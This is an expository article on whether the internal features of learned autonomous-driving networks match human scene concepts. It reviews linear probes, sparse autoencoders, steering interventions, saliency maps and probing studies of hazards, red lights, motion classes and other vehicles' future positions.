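# Do the features of learned driving networks match human scene concepts?

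## What it means for a network's features to match scene concepts

A learned driving policy is a neural network that maps what a vehicle senses, mostly camera images, to a planned path or to steering and braking commands. Engineers usually train it to imitate recorded human driving, adjusting its parameters until its output is close to what the human driver did. The network computes long lists of numbers between its input and output, and nobody assigns them a meaning. Some of these numbers may correlate with red lights, pedestrians or the car ahead. Interpretability research, the study of the inner workings of trained networks, examines whether they do and how closely.

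The question hardly arose for older driving systems, because people defined the concepts they used by hand. Stanley, the driverless car that won a 2005 desert race run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had around thirty software modules in six layers (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*). In a modular pipeline like this, a perception module passes an explicit list of objects and lanes to a planning module, which applies rules to it. After a bad decision, an engineer can check the list and find, for example, that perception missed a pedestrian.

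The list also leaves out information. Perception commonly reduces each moving object to a three-dimensional box, and later modules cannot recover what the box omits. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling into the road. The car should slow down on a residential street, because a child may follow the ball, but on a motorway hard braking may be more dangerous than hitting it. A modular system handles both cases only if its perception engineers made "ball" a class and its control engineers assigned balls different penalties in different settings. A single "end-to-end" network does not have to reduce the scene to such a list, so at night it could, for instance, use headlights reflecting off other objects as evidence of a car that the camera cannot see directly.

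Learned driving networks lack this list. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) points out that the interfaces that once allowed module-by-module testing disappear, and that developers debug by repeatedly selecting data and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses.

### From camera image to planned path

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) describes a small planner that uses one front camera. A pretrained image network divides the camera picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A separate vector of 384 numbers, the query, initially encodes the recent motion of the ego vehicle (the vehicle that the network drives) and the route intent (left, straight or right). Four processing blocks then update the query in turn, each adding a weighted mixture of information from the image patches. A small network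 uses the final query to produce speeds and turning rates for a set of candidate paths, and a simple model of vehicle motion converts these into positions on the road. A last component scores each candidate, and the planner outputs the one with the best score. The four blocks update only the query, so any information from the scene that affects the path must pass through it.

Planning by giving each of many candidate paths a score and choosing the best is called trajectory scoring. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as the recipe that the strongest end-to-end planners share. In the notation of Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SparseDriveV2*, the chosen path is

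$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} s(\tau, o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the sensor input at time $t$, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of candidates and $s$ is the learned score. (Here the highest score wins; the planner of Gagvani and colleagues works with costs, so the lowest does.) Some planners generate candidates afresh for each scene. Others draw on a fixed vocabulary, which engineers build by clustering recorded human trajectories. Such vocabularies usually hold several thousand paths, though Sun and colleagues reach 262,144 by combining 1,024 path shapes with 256 speed profiles.

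The score can measure how closely a path matches what a human did, whether it avoids collisions, or whether it obeys traffic rules. The planner in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) uses separate output heads to predict different rule-based scores. This helps researchers study the network's internals, because changing one activation may shift the scores of alternative paths even if the chosen path stays the same. Training a planner to predict whether a path complies with traffic lights also encourages it to encode the state of the light, but the training objective doesn't determine where in the activations it does so, or in what form.

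### Whose concepts

A scene concept is something in a road scene that people can name and label. The simplest are classes of road user (pedestrian, cyclist, lorry) and signs and signals (stop sign, red light). Elements of lane layout, such as merges, crossings and turn lanes, are more complex. Relations are more complex still. For example, a "lead vehicle" is the vehicle directly ahead in the ego vehicle's lane, so a car stops being one when the ego vehicle changes lanes, even though the car looks the same. The most complex concepts are whole situations, such as an unprotected left turn, in which the ego vehicle must cross oncoming traffic that no signal holds back.

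People divide driving scenes into concepts in different ways. Traffic law sorts by rights and duties, and in many countries someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. Drivers care more about what somebody may do next, so they distinguish a parked car with a person at the wheel from an empty one. Dataset labels depend on what annotators can mark consistently from images. For example, a dataset may label every lit red lamp as a red light, including one for the neighbouring turn lane, but legally the ego vehicle must obey the signal that governs its lane. For a driver, the relevant category may be closer to "I have to stop here", which also includes a police officer's raised hand.

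There is no single human vocabulary for a network to match, so a mismatch with one label set may only mean that its annotators divided scenes differently. The network may also divide scenes in a way that matches no human label set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that may lack any natural human description. It adds that most research has kept to concepts people readily understand.

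### Activations, features and superposition

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer computes for one input. A direction is a fixed vector $\phi$ in the same space, and the product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly an activation $h$ points that way. A feature is either a direction whose strength varies with the input or one unit of a sparse autoencoder (explained below). Researchers say a feature "fires" when its strength is high.

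Researchers define "feature" more or less strictly. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for a structure that both predicts a concept and affects the model's behaviour. A looser sense is more useful for studying driving policies, because the strict definition assumes what an investigator is trying to find out. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as properties that humans understand, but were wary of doing so because a network that predicts protein structure might rely on a chemical pattern that no chemist has recognised.

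Individual neurons, which are the coordinates of the activation, often don't correspond to single features because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In a driving policy, one neuron might respond to both red lights and wet asphalt.

A leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than the layer has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition with a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged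 as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, its neighbours appear slightly active too. This is tolerable if features rarely occur together.

Superposition seems plausible in driving networks, since most things that matter on the road (a level crossing, a fallen load, an ambulance) are missing from most frames. This is an inference, though, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far their small models generalise to real networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also stresses that superposition differs from polysemanticity. Neurons can respond to mixtures of features simply because the feature directions lie at an angle to the coordinate axes, even when there are more dimensions than features.

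### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

The oldest of the standard tools is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on frozen activations to predict a human label. For a yes-or-no concept such as "red light" it has the form

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes the result to a probability and training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. Alain and Bengio (2016), who introduced the term in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers: they take a reading and leave the model alone.

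A layer cannot hold more information about a scene than the input did, so a probe measures how accessible that information has become, and some of that accessibility may not come from training. In a handwritten digit recognition task, Alain and Bengio found that a probe's error fell from 8% on the raw input to 2% on the layers of an untrained network. Probe results therefore need a raw-input baseline, obtained by training the same probe on the network's input. Barez and colleagues also recommend training the probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting that accuracy, to see how much of the score comes from the probe's own capacity to memorise.

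A probe finds only what somebody has labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. In the version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers becomes a code $z$ with $m$ numbers, and then a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

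$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. The dictionary size $m$ is normally larger than $d$, so features in superposition may each get their own unit. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one unit's direction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, instead allowed any number of active units and added a penalty $\alpha\|z\|_1$ on their total strength.

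Both objectives reward accurate reconstruction from few parts. The hope is that people will recognise those parts, but neither objective rewards this. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme, an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k=1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each activation its own unit, yet would contain no structure. Reconstruction is also imperfect in practice. When they substituted the output of a 16-million-unit SAE for the corresponding activations inside GPT-4, the language model's performance fell to that of a model trained with about 10% of the computation. A driving SAE may likewise leave out something the planner needs. Choosing the dictionary size is also difficult, since one concept may be divided among several narrower features (feature splitting).

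Both tools observe. To learn whether a feature matters for the output, researchers change it and run the rest of the network. Steering raises or lowers a feature:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v,$$

with $\alpha$ as the strength. The direction $v$ can be the weights of a probe, a column of the SAE's dictionary, or simply the mean activation over scenes with a red light minus the mean over scenes without. Ablation sets a feature to zero or to its average. Motzkus and Bernhard use the average over the dataset and record the mean absolute change in each of the planner's output scores.

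Probe weights, dictionary columns and steering vectors all rely on the assumption that concepts lie along straight directions. Barez and colleagues judge that the evidence supports this for some concepts, and they cite counterexamples for others. All of these methods could therefore miss a concept that lies along a curve or across several interacting dimensions.

### Four claims about a red light

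The sentence "the network represents red lights" may make any of four claims:

1. The label is decodable: a linear probe on the activations predicts it.
2. One feature carries it.
3. That feature fires on little else.
4. The planner acts on it.

Decodability is the easiest to test, and it is useful to an auditor because it shows how far information travels through the network. If a probe can find the red light in an early layer but not in the last one before scoring, the network has either lost the information in between or encoded it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Low accuracy alone is not enough to tell which. The result also depends on which traffic the labelled red light applies to. At a junction with a red arrow for turning traffic and a green light for everyone else, "a lamp shows red" is true but "the ego vehicle must stop" may be false, and a probe could do well on one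 and badly on the other.

A successful probe returns a single direction $w$, but this doesn't prove that a single feature represents the red light, because training fits $w$ to the label. The network could have one feature for lights hanging overhead, another for lights on posts and a third for red glare in the rain, with the probe adding them up. Elhage and colleagues make the same distinction when they call "cat" and "car" features but "cat plus car" a mixture, even though it is also a direction. A fairer test starts from features found without labels. Gao and colleagues train a separate one-dimensional probe on each unit of an SAE and keep the best. If the best unit does far worse than a probe on the whole activation, the label is decodable but no single unit represents it.

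A single unit appeals to auditors because it gives them one number to log per frame and one place to check after a crash.

How useful the log is depends on what else makes the unit fire. Suppose a red light governs the ego vehicle in 5% of frames, and a unit fires on 95% of those frames and on 5% of the others. Although the unit is a good detector by most measures, half of the frames in which it fires contain no such light, because the other frames are so much more common. These false positives might show brake lights, stop signs or a stationary queue. Someone who looks only at the twenty scenes where the unit fires most strongly could miss them. Cunningham and colleagues found a unit in a language model whose strong activations were nearly all on apostrophes, while weaker ones included other punctuation.

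The same unit shows that the claims are not strictly ordered from weaker to stronger. It fired on apostrophes only in some contexts, and other units fired on the rest. A driving feature that fires only on red arrows would be just as selective, but it would miss other red lights, so it would not reliably indicate whether one is present. An auditor needs evidence of few false alarms, so that firing indicates a red light, and few misses, so that silence indicates there was none.

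Even a feature that detects a scene concept perfectly may have no influence on the planned path. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests in which probes recovered a property from a network's activations with high accuracy although the task did not require it. At most red lights in a driving recording, the car ahead is already braking and the ego vehicle is already slowing. A planner could produce every one of those stops from the lead vehicle and its own recent motion, without using its red-light feature. Brake lights would then be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data without being the reason for it. Gagvani and colleagues let past motion enter their planner only through the initial query, because earlier studies had achieved strong results from past motion alone on open-loop tests, which compare the planned path with a recording instead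 of letting the planner control the car.

Auditors need this claim most because it bears on scenes where the cues don't occur together, such as a red light at an empty junction at night with no other car to follow. Barez and colleagues therefore accept using probes to find out what information is present and to suggest what to test next, but they list assessing safety from probe results as an inappropriate use.

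Interventions can mislead too. If ablating the red-light feature leaves the stop unchanged, the planner may not depend on the light, or it may be using a second copy of the information. If raising the feature in a green-light scene makes the car brake, the feature can influence the path, but the planner may not rely on it in ordinary traffic. Raising it may also have disturbed several other features or created an activation that no real scene produces. An auditor would want to ablate the feature in recorded red-light scenes as well as raise it in green-light ones, and some of the recordings should have no other road users at the junction, so that their behavior can't explain the stop.

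## Early probes for hazards, speed and road-user type

In 2016, engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA trained a small network to steer a car from one front camera, then turned its activations into pictures to see what it had learned. The only training target was the human driver's steering, yet *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) reported that the network had learned to detect the outline of a road. The evidence came from two camera images. For an unpaved road, the activations in the first two layers traced the road's edges, and for a forest they looked like noise. This evidence is thin because early layers of image networks generally respond to strong contrasts, and the edge of a road is one.

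A year later the group, which now called its network PilotNet, published a way to make saliency maps showing which parts of an image mattered most for steering. Each of PilotNet's five convolutional layers produces a stack of feature maps, grids that record how strongly a learned pattern matches at each place in the image. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) averaged the maps within each layer. They enlarged the deepest layer's average to the size of the previous layer's, multiplied the two, and repeated this with the result until they reached the input image.

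The resulting masks highlighted lane lines and the lower edges of cars, but not the nearly horizontal line of a pedestrian crossing. On a street without markings they highlighted parked cars, and elsewhere they highlighted the grass beside the road. One mask highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a type that, as far as the engineers knew, had never appeared in the training data. The engineers concluded that PilotNet had learned to recognise relevant objects.

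They also tested the masks by enlarging the highlighted regions by 30 pixels, sliding them sideways while the rest of the picture stayed in place, and feeding the result to the network. Over a sample of 200 images, the steering changed almost as much as when they slid the whole picture, while sliding only the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that PilotNet's steering depended on those parts of the image.

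The pictures don't show what PilotNet represented at each location, because averaging the feature maps discards which map was active. Without that information, one can't tell a "car" feature from a "grass" feature. In the street without markings, Bojarski and colleagues described the parked cars as indicating the edge of the road. A network with a single feature for "edge of the drivable strip", and none for cars, could have produced all of these pictures, and lane keeping needs little more than that.

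The masks also leave out the last part of the computation. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, showed that the method gives a pixel $X$ the value

$$\phi(X) = c\,\gamma(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P} a_e,$$

where $\gamma(X)$ is the pixel's brightness value, each $P$ is a path from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, the $a_e$ are the activations along that path, and $c$ is a constant. The three later layers that turn the feature maps into a steering command don't appear in the formula. Two networks with the same convolutional layers would get the same mask even if one steered by lane markings and the other by grass. The sliding test makes up for this, but only for the highlighted regions taken together.

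Testing image regions one at a time can show that many of the highlighted ones don't affect a network's output. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017) describes a steering network with a built-in attention layer that weights parts of the image. On two driving datasets, 62% and 58% of the patches emphasised by this layer had no causal effect on the output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) raises a more general doubt by showing that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that some of these findings may be artefacts of the chosen tasks. Still, a 2024 review, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, describes heat maps as potentially fragile, unreliable and difficult to check for correctness.

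By 2020 PilotNet could steer for about 500 km of highway between human takeovers, but its developers had become pessimistic about understanding it in detail. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) states that "high performance inevitably comes at the price of fine-grained explainability". A linear probe needs only a label and a frozen network, so it can be used without a detailed explanation.

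### Reading hazards from a frozen encoder

Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2020), in *Action-based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, used probes to measure how much a network learns about hazards when it learns only from examples of driving. The network's encoder turned each observation into a vector $z_t$ of 512 numbers. An observation consisted of a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left at the next junction". The driving data was 50 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator by its autopilot, which was used in place of a human expert.

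They trained the encoder in three ways. In behaviour cloning, a small additional network predicts the autopilot's action $a_t$ (steering, throttle and brake) from $z_t$. In the inverse model, a network $f_{im}$ takes the vectors for two successive observations and predicts the action that led from one to the other. The forward model keeps this and adds a network $f_{wd}$ that predicts the next vector from the current one and the action, so training minimises

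$$|f_{im}(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t| + |f_{wd}(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1}|.$$

The second term would be useless on its own because an encoder that always output zeros could satisfy it. None of the three methods uses labels for anything in the scene.

Xiao and colleagues then froze each encoder and trained linear layers on about half an hour of driving labelled with affordances, which are variables that describe what a scene means for the driver. "Pedestrian hazard" is true when a pedestrian is in the ego vehicle's lane less than 10 metres away. "Vehicle hazard" is the same for cars, vans, motorbikes and cyclists. "Red light" is true when a red signal that applies to the ego lane is within 10 metres. The fourth affordance is the angle between the ego vehicle and its lane. These labels are closer to what the driver has to do than to what is visible, so they suit a driving policy better than most object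 labels would.

The table gives results for a second simulated town that was not used to train the encoders. The first three columns are F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses into one number (100 is perfect), and the last three are average errors in degrees. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues also probed an untrained encoder, one trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, and one trained by a contrastive method to detect whether two frames are consecutive.

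| Encoder training | Pedestrian hazard | Vehicle hazard | Red light | Angle, left turn | Angle, straight | Angle, right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 50 | 42 | 11.4° | 1.9° | 24.7° |
| ImageNet | 37 | 75 | 47 | 11.7° | 2.8° | 25.6° |
| Contrastive | 47 | 53 | 53 | 10.4° | 2.6° | 18.8° |
| Forward model | 50 | 63 | 60 | 5.4° | 0.5° | 6.6° |
| Inverse model | 49 | 78 | 70 | 3.6° | 0.5° | 3.8° |
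| Behaviour cloning | 47 | 81 | 75 | 4.9° | 1.2° | 6.3° |

Training on actions helped most with the lane angle and the red light. It added little for vehicles beyond what ImageNet already provided. The behaviour-cloning encoder did poorly on pedestrians, scoring no better than the contrastive one. Its score was about the same in the training town (46), so the unfamiliar surroundings don't explain the weak result. Differences between rows are easier to interpret than the absolute scores, because F1 depends on how common a label is. If a third of the frames were positive, a probe that always predicted "yes" would score 50.

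Worse driving also lowered the inverse model's scores. In a second comparison, with 20 hours of data for each encoder, Xiao and colleagues replaced the autopilot with random driving, which caused accidents and went onto the pavement. The score for red lights fell from 73 to 59 and the score for pedestrians from 45 to 26. This is probably because a car driven at random doesn't brake in response to hazards, so its actions carry little information about them.

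The red-light probe, however, could rely largely on the car's speed, which the encoder receives directly. The autopilot stops at red lights, so in its recordings a stationary car strongly suggests a red light or a vehicle just ahead. The untrained encoder is only a partial control, because training might simply make the speed easier to read. A probe on the speed and the command alone would have shown how much the camera contributed. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later included a raw-input baseline of this sort. The lane-angle result is less exposed to this problem, since neither the speed nor the command determines the angle.

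Xiao and colleagues then used the affordances to drive. They fine-tuned the whole network on five hours of labelled data and passed its predictions to a simple hand-tuned controller, which braked whenever the network predicted any of the three hazards. In the new town, the network pretrained with behaviour cloning completed 83% of routes on empty streets, 61% in regular traffic and 25% in dense traffic, compared with 57%, 37% and 10% without pretraining. The pretrained network ran 8% of red lights, compared with 18% without pretraining.

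The comparison with a behaviour-cloning network that controlled the car is more relevant to what a planner acts on. The network ran 63% of the red lights in the new town and 74% in the town where it had trained. Yet a linear probe on the frozen behaviour-cloning encoder detected red lights in the training town with an F1 score of 86. This looks like a clear case of a policy not using information that is present in the encoder.

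I would be cautious about it for two reasons, both of which concern what the two numbers measure.

The direct driver was a retrained version of an earlier model, so it wasn't exactly the network that was probed. The probe's score also comes from autopilot recordings, in which many red-light frames presumably show a car already waiting, whereas a policy runs a light while approaching it. A probe that mostly recognised a stopped car would score well but not help on the approach. Raising or removing the red-light direction inside the direct driver could have separated these explanations, but Xiao and colleagues didn't intervene on activations.

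### Motion classes in three forecasting networks

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) did intervene, but on a different kind of network, the motion forecasters Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. These take lists of road users' past positions, orientations, speeds and accelerations, together with map data and traffic-light states, and predict six possible future paths for a road user. They have no camera input and don't control a vehicle.

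Movement has no ready-made labels, so Taş and Wagner cut it into classes:

- Speed is low below 25 km/h, moderate from 25 to 50, high above 50, and "backwards" when negative.
- Direction is straight if the changes in heading add up to less than 15°, and otherwise left or right, with a separate class for stationary road users.
- Acceleration depends on the distance travelled divided by the distance that the initial speed would have produced. A ratio under 0.9 counts as decelerating, one over 1.1 as accelerating, and anything between as constant.
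- Agent type separates vehicles from pedestrians and other road users.

The researchers chose the thresholds after looking at how the data were distributed. A speed of 25 km/h has no special meaning to a driver, so a probe that separates 24 from 26 km/h has found a boundary they chose.

Linear probes predicted direction, speed, acceleration and agent type well on two datasets, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Accuracy was highest for agent type on both. On Waymo, accuracy for direction reached 80% early in training, while accuracy for speed and acceleration kept improving. With equally long recordings from each dataset, the speed probe for RedMotion reached 94.5% on Waymo and 75.3% on Argoverse.

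Some of this accuracy comes from class imbalance. Low speed makes up 62% of the Waymo examples and 53% of the Argoverse ones, so a probe that always predicted "low" would be right more than half the time. The Argoverse labels also look doubtful, with 24% of examples in the "backwards" class, compared with 4% for Waymo. Taş and Wagner attribute such differences to more diverse traffic, but about half of the Argoverse examples are stationary, and slightly negative speed readings from parked cars might explain many of the "backwards" labels.

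A more basic limitation is that the input already contains speed, acceleration and orientation. In RedMotion, the probed layers process only the road user's past motion. In Wayformer, they are three simple layers that process the motion data before it is combined with map data. A successful speed probe at that point shows that the layers preserve a value from the input, which is easier than detecting a red light from camera pixels. Taş and Wagner do not report a probe on the raw input, which might have performed about as well.

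They interpret the high accuracies as "neural collapse", a term for the tendency of a trained classifier's activations to gather in tight clusters, one per class. They also measured the clustering directly, for each pair of classes $c$ and $c'$, as

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\|\mu_c - \mu_{c'}\|^2},$$

where $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance within a class and $\mu_c$ its mean. Tight, well-separated clusters give a value near zero. RedMotion's values were 0.95 on Waymo and 2.46 on Argoverse, so the spread within classes was about as large as the separation between them, or larger. A linear probe can still work under these conditions, because much of the spread may lie in directions that it disregards. But "collapse" seems too strong a word.

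### Steering a forecast with control vectors

To test whether these directions affect the forecasts, Taş and Wagner built control vectors from opposed examples: low against high speed, decelerating against accelerating, left against right, and pedestrian against vehicle. For each pair, they subtracted one group's activations from the other's and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the differences varied most. They then steered the forecasts by adding this vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\tau$, to the activations at every past time step.

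In a refined version, they first passed both groups through the encoder of an SAE. They took the difference between the resulting codes $S^{+}$ and $S^{-}$, and used the decoder to return to the original space:

$$v = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{PCA}(S^{+} - S^{-}) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

On Waymo, the speed vector changed the forecast speed almost in proportion to $\tau$ over a range of plus or minus 50%. The correlation was 0.988 for the plain vector and 0.993 for the refined one. With the refined vector, setting $\tau$ to $-50$ slowed the forecast by roughly 50%. The forecasts also stayed plausible in the examples that Taş and Wagner show. For example, when they sped up a car that was about to turn right, its predicted route also changed to one that fitted the lanes.

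They then halved the future speeds in the Waymo validation data, to imitate a place where people drive more slowly, and applied the refined vector at $-50$. The share of forecasts that missed the true path fell from 58% to 24%. This is a useful correction, but it was an easy case for the method because the artificial change was in speed and they knew its size.

So speed, unlike the hazards in Xiao and colleagues' probes, passes a causal test. It is less clear that the vector represents only speed. The plain vectors for speed, acceleration and agent type pointed in almost the same direction. Speed and acceleration were 11.5° apart, speed and agent type 10.9°, and acceleration and agent type 6.8°, whereas unrelated directions in a 128-dimensional space would usually be close to 90° apart.

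Taş and Wagner expected this, because vehicles move faster than pedestrians. In the Waymo data, vehicles average about 12 metres per second, cyclists 7 and pedestrians 1.5. The 25 km/h threshold is about 7 metres per second, so nearly all pedestrians fall in the low-speed class, and comparing low with high speed largely means comparing pedestrians with vehicles. Adding the agent-type vector has much the same effect as adding the speed vector, so it could hardly serve as a "pedestrian" feature. Yet the probes predicted agent type more accurately than anything else, which suggests that the activations encode agent type in other directions that the control vector mostly misses.

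The left-to-right vector also has side effects. In one Argoverse scene, pushing a left-turning car further left made it accelerate, and pushing it strongly right made it stop. Taş and Wagner suggest that the car accelerated because drivers speed up out of bends, and that it stopped because the push to the right cancelled the left turn and made its past motion almost stationary. However, the direction vector lies about 123° from the speed vector, so moving towards "right" also means moving partly towards "slow", which may be a simpler explanation.

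The speed thresholds used to choose examples can affect how well the vector works. A vector built from low and moderate speeds worked as well as the original, but for one built from moderate and high speeds, the correlation with the forecast speed dropped to 0.355. If the network encoded speed along one straight line, either pair should have produced a working vector. The original vector may instead capture the difference between slow and not slow, or between pedestrians and vehicles. Speed might also follow a curve in activation space, a possibility that Taş and Wagner leave for later work.

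The method did much worse on Argoverse. Contrasting low and high speeds gave poor results, so Taş and Wagner built the vector from low and moderate speeds instead, but it still couldn't slow forecasts by more than 3%. They link this to the lower probe accuracy on that dataset and argue that control vectors need well-separated classes. That is plausible, but two datasets are too few to establish it, especially since they also differ in how many road users are stationary or moving "backwards".

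Even the Waymo result may show only that the model predicts a different future speed when given a different past speed, as any competent forecaster should. Adding the speed vector to the encoding of a car's past may have nearly the same effect as changing the past speed in the input. Comparing the two edits would show whether the vector does anything more. The SAE doesn't help answer this, because Taş and Wagner used it only to clean up the vectors. It worked best with 128 units, no more than the layer's width, and they didn't examine what individual units respond to.

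## Probing driving policies for the movements of other vehicles

Taş and Wagner's probes could read a vehicle's speed from a forecasting network, but the input already contained the speed, so it was unclear what the network had contributed. Jeon and colleagues addressed this by reporting how much each probe improved on a raw-input baseline. They also chose a harder target, another vehicle's position one to four seconds in the future. Drivers make forecasts like this all the time, as when they expect a car in the next lane to cut in.

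The three networks in the study all learned from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. A behaviour-cloning (BC) policy imitated recorded drivers, while a reinforcement-learning (RL) policy learned by trial and error in a simulator. Both are small, with under 1.5 million parameters each, and output only the ego vehicle's next movement. SMART, a published forecasting model, predicts paths for up to 32 vehicles at once. It has no ego vehicle, so the researchers treated one vehicle in each scene as the ego and probed SMART for the movements of the vehicle nearest to it.

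None of the three uses a camera. The two policies receive a list of up to 127 surrounding vehicles and the 200 nearest points of the road map, and each vehicle has its own activation of 128 numbers inside the network. The input therefore already identifies the vehicles, and the probes test only what the network infers about their movements. The simulator couldn't handle traffic lights or overpasses, so for the two policies Jeon and colleagues left out all scenes that contained them. This reduced the dataset from over 400,000 scenes to about 90,000, and the policies' results don't cover red lights.

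### A grid of future positions

To make future position a target for a linear classifier, Jeon and colleagues laid a grid of 8 × 8 cells over the area around the ego vehicle. The grid reaches 50 metres in each direction, so each cell is 12.5 metres square. For each horizon $s$ (1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds), a probe takes the activation $g_o$ of another vehicle $o$ and assigns each cell $l$ a probability,

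$$p(l) = \frac{\exp(w_l^s \cdot g_o + b_l^s)}{\sum_{k=1}^{64} \exp(w_k^s \cdot g_o + b_k^s)},$$

where $w_l^s$ is the weight vector for that cell. The researchers later used these weight vectors to alter the network's activations. They scored the probes with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the individual cells, so a cell that vehicles rarely enter counts as much as a busy one.

The baseline matters here because a probe on the raw input can already predict some movements. A parked car stays where it is, and a car on a straight road mostly keeps going. The networks also receive different amounts of history. BC gets the last five time steps (each a tenth of a second), RL gets only the current one, and SMART gets eleven. BC might therefore score higher than RL because of its longer history and not because of anything it learned. Subtracting the baseline score removes some of that advantage.

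The table shows the gain over the raw-input baseline, in points of macro F1 out of 100.

| Training scenes | BC, 1 second | BC, 4 seconds | RL, 1 second | RL, 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.8 |
| 80,000 | 6.1 | 1.6 | – | – |

BC's gain grew with more data up to 10,000 scenes, roughly where its driving stopped improving. RL had a clear gain after only 100 scenes, but with more training it lost that gain at the longer horizons. At four seconds, a probe on the raw input eventually did slightly better. Jeon and colleagues write that RL's gain was still above BC's at 10,000 scenes, but in their figures it is below BC's at every horizon except two seconds. SMART had about the same gain as the fully trained BC policy at one second and kept that gain up to four seconds.

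The scores behind these gains are low. BC's probes stayed below 10 out of 100 for other vehicles, compared with over 50 for the ego vehicle's future position. This is odd, because predicting that every vehicle stays in its current cell would be right for all the parked ones. The published list of input features for surrounding vehicles includes speed, size and goal but not current position. That omission would explain the low scores, but it is probably a mistake in the list, since it's hard to see how a policy could avoid cars without their positions.

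The baseline is also weak because a linear probe can't extrapolate a car's path at constant speed, which involves multiplying the car's speed by a function of its heading. A small network can learn to approximate this, so some of the gain may reflect simple geometry rather than anticipation of what a driver will do. A baseline that moved each vehicle straight ahead at its current speed would have separated the two. The breakdown by type of movement doesn't remove this doubt, since BC's gain in accuracy at one second was 11.5 points for straight paths but only 8.3 for turns and 5.2 for reversing.

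For safety, the vehicles that matter most are the ones that could hit the ego vehicle. Jeon and colleagues compared each vehicle's gain (the extra probability that the probe gave to the correct cell) with its distance from the ego vehicle one second later. After 100 training scenes, the two were only weakly related. After 10,000 and 80,000, the gain was clearly larger for vehicles that would be close, but among these it didn't distinguish vehicles that were approaching from those that were moving away. The activations seem to contain more information about nearby vehicles, which overlap only partly with the cars a driver would watch out for.

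### Removing the other vehicles

Jeon and colleagues removed random fractions of the vehicles from 10,000 validation scenes and let the policies drive in the simulator. With every other vehicle removed, both the BC and RL policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their destinations. This suggests that the policies don't treat other vehicles only as obstacles, since an empty road should then be easier to drive. The decline was smaller with more training data. The researchers attribute it to a spurious reliance on other vehicles and to the scarcity of recordings in which a car drives alone.

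For an older benchmark, *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), people labelled which road users in Waymo scenes influenced the recording vehicle. Five labellers judged each 20-second scene, and a road user counted as relevant if any of them picked it. On average, only 13% of road users counted as relevant. The researchers then deleted all the others and had three forecasting models predict the recording vehicle's path again. If the labellers were right, the deletions didn't change the path the models should predict.

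Each model predicts six paths, and its error is the average distance between the true path and the closest of the six. Deleting the irrelevant road users changed this error by 7 to 23 centimetres on average, or 25–38% depending on the model. These figures count changes in either direction, and about 43% of the forecasts improved. The net increase in error was much smaller, with the average for one model, MultiPath++, rising from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. Most forecasts barely changed, but in a few scenes the error changed by between one and eight metres.

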